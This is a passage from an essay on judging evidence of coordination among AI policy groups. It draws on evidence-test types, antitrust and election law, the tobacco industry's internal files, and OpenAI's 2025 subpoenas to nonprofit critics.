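| Hoop | 98% | 50% | 2 | 0.04 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 0.2% | 100 | 0.8 |
| Doubly decisive | 98% | 1% | 98 | 0.02 |

Finding a shared funder slightly raises the odds of coordination, and finding none lowers them by about as much.

A hoop test checks a condition that must hold if a claim is true. Failing the test rules the claim out, but passing it proves little. For RAND to have shaped the executive order, its staff must have made their proposals before the White House finished the text. They did, but so did other people with similar ideas. The theory that Matt Clifford's appointment led Britain to hold its AI safety summit fails a hoop test, because Rishi Sunak had announced the summit two months before the appointment.

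An email in which a funder told a think tank what to conclude would be near-conclusive evidence of central direction, since independent think tanks almost never receive one. Not finding such an email is only weak evidence against central direction, because funders may give such instructions by phone, and outsiders seldom see their email anyway. Urban Legend's tracking links are nearly as strong as evidence that one marketing company was used, but not as evidence of any client's identity.

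Doubly decisive evidence would settle the matter either way. The complete correspondence between Coxon and the public relations firm DEY. might do this for the claim that the firm planned his launch, because it would show when they were first in touch. But if somebody had deleted messages from before the resignation, the first surviving one would make their contact appear to have started later than it did.

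### What antitrust and election law add

American courts have had to decide what counts as proof of a secret agreement for more than a century, mostly in price-fixing cases. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but not from behaving alike. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), consumers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct newcomers in their own. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by seven votes to two because the consumers had only described parallel conduct and asserted that an agreement lay behind it, while each company had good reasons of its own to resist newcomers and stay where it was.

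In terms of probability, the ratio was close to 1. The Court said it would have been more telling if, for example, several competitors had made the same complicated and unprecedented price change at the same moment, for no other apparent reason. Lower courts also look for "plus factors", such as conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals had agreed to do the same. A fair equivalent in AI policy would be a think tank holding back its own finished report so that another group's could appear first. Publishing a report in the week of a big AI story would not be equivalent, because every think tank wants to do that.

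Twombly covers what a plaintiff must allege before a case can go ahead, which is a lower standard than proof. The well-known difficulty is that evidence of a secret agreement is usually in the defendants' files, which the plaintiff can't demand until the case has survived this stage. The Court accepted that difficulty partly because searching a company's files is so expensive that the threat of a search alone can force an innocent defendant to settle.

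Antitrust law is useful here for its reasoning about evidence, even though it doesn't prohibit joint lobbying. In Noerr, a 1961 case, railroads had hired a public relations firm to turn the public and legislators against truckers. The firm presented much of its material as the spontaneous views of independent people. This was astroturfing, but the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act didn't apply to a campaign for legislation.

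Election law is more specific about contact. If a group plans an advertisement with a federal candidate, the law treats the cost as a contribution to the candidate. The Federal Election Commission's test has three parts, which concern who paid, what the advertisement contains and how the two sides behaved. Any of these is enough for the conduct part:

- The candidate's side requested or suggested the advertisement, or agreed to the group's suggestion.
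- It was materially involved in decisions about the content, audience or timing.
- The two sides had a substantial discussion in which the group learned the campaign's plans or needs.
- A supplier or former employee who had worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days used or passed on such information.
- The group republished the campaign's own material.

Nobody has to prove a formal agreement, but sharing a supplier isn't enough to meet the test. The supplier must also have used or passed on information that mattered to the advertisement. The same test is a sensible one for DEY., which reportedly has many clients in AI safety. DEY. helped two clients coordinate if it told one about the other's unpublished plans and they timed their interviews accordingly, but not if it merely had both as clients.

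### Strategies that people post in public

Most of the conduct test exempts information from public sources, and American campaigns exploit this. A candidate who may not privately tell a friendly super PAC which advertisements to run can post the same advice on a campaign website, often in a red box, where the super PAC's staff know to look. The two sides are still coordinating in the strict sense, since one acts on the other's message, but they are doing it in public.

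Effective altruists have also published a lot about their strategy, including Muehlhauser's study of how fields grow, career advice from 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum's advertisement for Tarbell's fellowships. Such documents are good evidence of what their authors wanted on a known date, and much better than guesses based on their job histories. They are weaker evidence of what anyone else did, because thousands of readers can follow the same career advice without coordinating.

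After an event, it is also easy to find an earlier post that seems to have predicted it. Suppose a forum has 2,000 posts about strategy, and each has a one in 500 chance of resembling some later news story. The chance that at least one does is about 98%. An investigator should therefore check how many posts recommended something else, whether commenters rejected the idea, and above all whether an organisation with money or staff then adopted it. A post that a funder cited when approving a grant is far stronger evidence than one with a similar theme and 12 readers.

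Companies and their lobbyists rarely debate strategy on public forums, so counting public posts about strategy would make safety groups look like the only ones with a plan. If candid posts were used mainly for attacks, the people who write them would also learn to move to private chats, and later investigators would have fewer posts to study.

### What the tobacco companies' files revealed

Private records are the strongest evidence because they can show contact, intention and timing together, and because the people who wrote them often didn't expect outsiders to read them. The American tobacco industry's internal records are the best-known example.

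In the 1950s, rival cigarette companies publicly gave similar answers to research linking smoking with cancer. In January 1954 they published a joint advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers, and promised to support research into smoking and health. An outsider could reasonably have concluded that the companies were openly working together to defend their sales.

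The files revealed private coordination that the companies' parallel public denials could never have proved. The heads of most of the big firms had met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, and the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton had planned the response with them. In a 1969 document, Brown & Williamson described the aim as "Doubt is our product." In a 1972 memo, an executive at the industry's lobbying body wrote that the industry had used "a single strategy" for nearly 20 years, which included creating doubt about the health charge without denying it.

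Getting these files took leaks and lawsuits. A paralegal copied thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's documents, and the copies reached a professor in California in 1994. Minnesota's lawsuit then forced the companies to produce millions more pages, and the industry's 1998 settlement with 46 states required the companies to put documents online. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, relied heavily on such records when she ruled that the companies had run a joint scheme for decades to deceive the public.

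Internal records can be inaccurate or incomplete. Employees boast to their bosses, and public relations firms exaggerate to their clients, so a memo claiming credit for a new law needs checking against the law's drafts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI alleged that Elon Musk's AI company had told employees to use messaging tools that automatically delete conversations. If that allegation is right, even a thorough search of the company's files could miss a plan.

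Nobody has comparable archives for the AI safety movement or for most of its opponents. Lawsuits have begun to produce some records from AI companies, and records from one case can become available in another. After the trial of Musk's case against OpenAI, a judge let the plaintiffs in a separate copyright case have the depositions of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026).

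### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI tried to obtain records of this kind from its non-profit critics in 2025. Musk, one of its founders, had sued the company over its plan to become a more conventional for-profit business, and it filed counterclaims against him in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). CTV News reported that in August the judge ruled Musk must face the company's claims that he had tried to harm it through press statements, social media posts, lawsuits and a "sham bid" for its assets.

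By then, the company also suspected other critics. In a May letter to California's attorney general defending the restructuring, OpenAI (2025) wrote that powerful detractors, including Musk, had sponsored a false narrative to help their own businesses. Politico (2025) obtained another letter, in which OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary accused Musk of a "coordinated campaign via bad-faith tactics". She suggested that a non-profit, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, was echoing his arguments. The coalition denied that Musk funded it and named the Harvard professor Larry Lessig as one of its donors.

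OpenAI also complained to California's political ethics commission that the coalition had broken lobbying law and had hidden ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). The coalition had supported a state bill that might have hindered the restructuring.

OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits and asked for much more than evidence of funding from Musk. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, gives the fullest account. The Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, received two 15-page subpoenas in August. OpenAI asked for the name of every funder, with dates and amounts, and for all the group's documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. Some of these came from confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston suggested to Field that Musk was an unlikely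 funder, because the group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year.

OpenAI asked Encode, the youth group that sponsored California's AI safety bills, for its communications about one of them, SB 53. It reportedly asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for documents on SB 1047. It also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation for information about Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Meta, and for everything the foundation had on OpenAI's structure. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, called the subpoena "a fishing expedition" and said the foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

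Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X. He said that opposition from several organisations after Musk sued had raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination" (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Encode, one of these organisations, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon told critics that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and, according to The Decoder, called delivery by a sheriff's deputy standard procedure. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only suggested ways to make it consistent with other standards.

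Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, replied that Musk doesn't fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Encode formally refused to hand over any documents and had heard nothing more by 10 October (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", though he thought Musk was out to get OpenAI.

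It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask whether Musk was secretly paying its critics, since such payments would have supported its claim that he was running a campaign against it. Musk was already known to have given $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena. But Encode's messages about SB 53 could hardly help answer the question. Encode openly sponsored the bill and would have written such messages whether or not Musk was paying, so their likelihood ratio is about 1.

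Opposing OpenAI's restructuring was weak evidence too. The San Francisco Foundation's press release *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* announced a petition signed by more than 50 organisations. They acted together in public, and people who care about charitable assets had an obvious reason to object when a charity was giving up some control over assets worth up to $300 billion. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another safety group, told Zeff that much of the AI safety community criticises Musk's own company, xAI. This counts somewhat against the theory that Musk leads the community, although a front might also criticise him to hide the connection.

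O'Leary found the groups' evasiveness suspicious. The Decoder quotes her complaint that they "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about who funds them. But independent groups also have reasons to refuse, such as legal costs and promises to donors. Suppose 95% of secretly funded groups would refuse a demand this broad, and 80% of independent ones would too. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a group was secretly funded should then raise that to only 23% after a refusal.

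### What the court records have shown since

Field reports that a judge who had allowed OpenAI to seek records on Musk's attempts to acquire the company said in August that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on 29 August the magistrate judge blocked further requests for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer and any involvement by Meta, and ruled that they must wait. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena more than a month later, on 2 October.

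The filings support part of OpenAI's suspicion, since they indicate that Musk approached Zuckerberg about assembling investors to finance a takeover of OpenAI. But Fortune (2026) reports that neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed a letter of intent or made a bid. The filings are therefore strong evidence that Musk looked for a powerful ally, but much weaker evidence that he and Zuckerberg carried out a joint plan.

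OpenAI describes the relationship more confidently. Its account of the dispute, *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, refers to evidence that Musk "coordinated" with Zuckerberg in repeated attempts to undermine OpenAI's mission, and to reports of a smear campaign by Musk and his intermediaries. The account doesn't name any of the subpoenaed non-profits. OpenAI had strong reason to publicise proof that Musk was paying them, so the omission is some evidence that it never found any.

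That lack of evidence would count for more if the search had been complete. If a full search missed secret funding 20% of the time, finding nothing would lower a 20% initial probability of such funding to about 5%. Encode handed over nothing, so no full search of its records took place. However, a payer would also have records, and according to NDTV, Musk's lawyers said that he and xAI had already given OpenAI their documents about the bid. Those documents may not have covered gifts to non-profits.

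The trial didn't answer the question either. Musk lost in 2026 because the court found that he had brought his claims too late, which doesn't show whether his arguments about the restructuring were right, let alone whether others who made them were working for him. OpenAI's letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, sent a few weeks before the trial, doesn't settle the question because it is only another accusation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that the letter asked them to investigate Musk for possible "improper and anti-competitive behavior".

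### The cost of forcing groups to disclose

Looking for coordination can harm the people under suspicion even when they have done nothing wrong. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said every insurer he approached afterwards refused to cover The Midas Project's legal costs, and that at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Many of the non-profit leaders Zeff contacted would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy later listed the subpoenas among the reasons leaders of other charities were uneasy about OpenAI's foundation.

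American courts treat this kind of harm as a threat to freedom of association. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, whose members had lost jobs and faced violence after their names became known. In 2021 the Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors to the state. One challenger was a foundation tied to the Koch family, whose gifts Farrell used in his climate studies, and the American Civil Liberties Union supported its challenge. Donor privacy protects people on every side of a dispute, including those researchers would most like to trace.

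The closest precedent for OpenAI's subpoenas is Perry v. Schwarzenegger (2010), from the federal appeals court that covers California. Opponents of the state's ban on same-sex marriage wanted the internal messages of the campaign that had promoted it. The court held that anyone seeking such messages must show that the messages are highly relevant, keep the request narrow, and be unable to get the information elsewhere. OpenAI's question about Musk's money could probably meet that standard, but its request for Encode's messages about SB 53 probably couldn't.

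Privacy also has a drawback, because it lets wealthy donors influence politics without the public knowing. The Supreme Court accepted this argument for election advertising in Citizens United (2010). That decision freed companies to spend on elections, but eight of the nine justices also upheld rules that make certain advertisers identify themselves and their donors. Such rules mostly don't cover charities that argue about AI policy or groups such as Build American AI that promote the industry's views.

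OpenAI could have got most of what it needed from a narrower request, asking each group to state under oath whether it had received money or instructions from Musk, Meta or anyone acting for them. Johnston told OpenAI on X that he would have answered the question about Musk with "a simple 'man I wish'". A sworn answer would have been stronger evidence, because lying under oath is a crime. If other evidence had contradicted a group's answer, the court could have appointed a neutral reviewer to read the group's messages and release only the relevant ones. The same procedure would suit a lawsuit over whether a safety funder dictates its grantees' conclusions or whether a chipmaker pays influencers.
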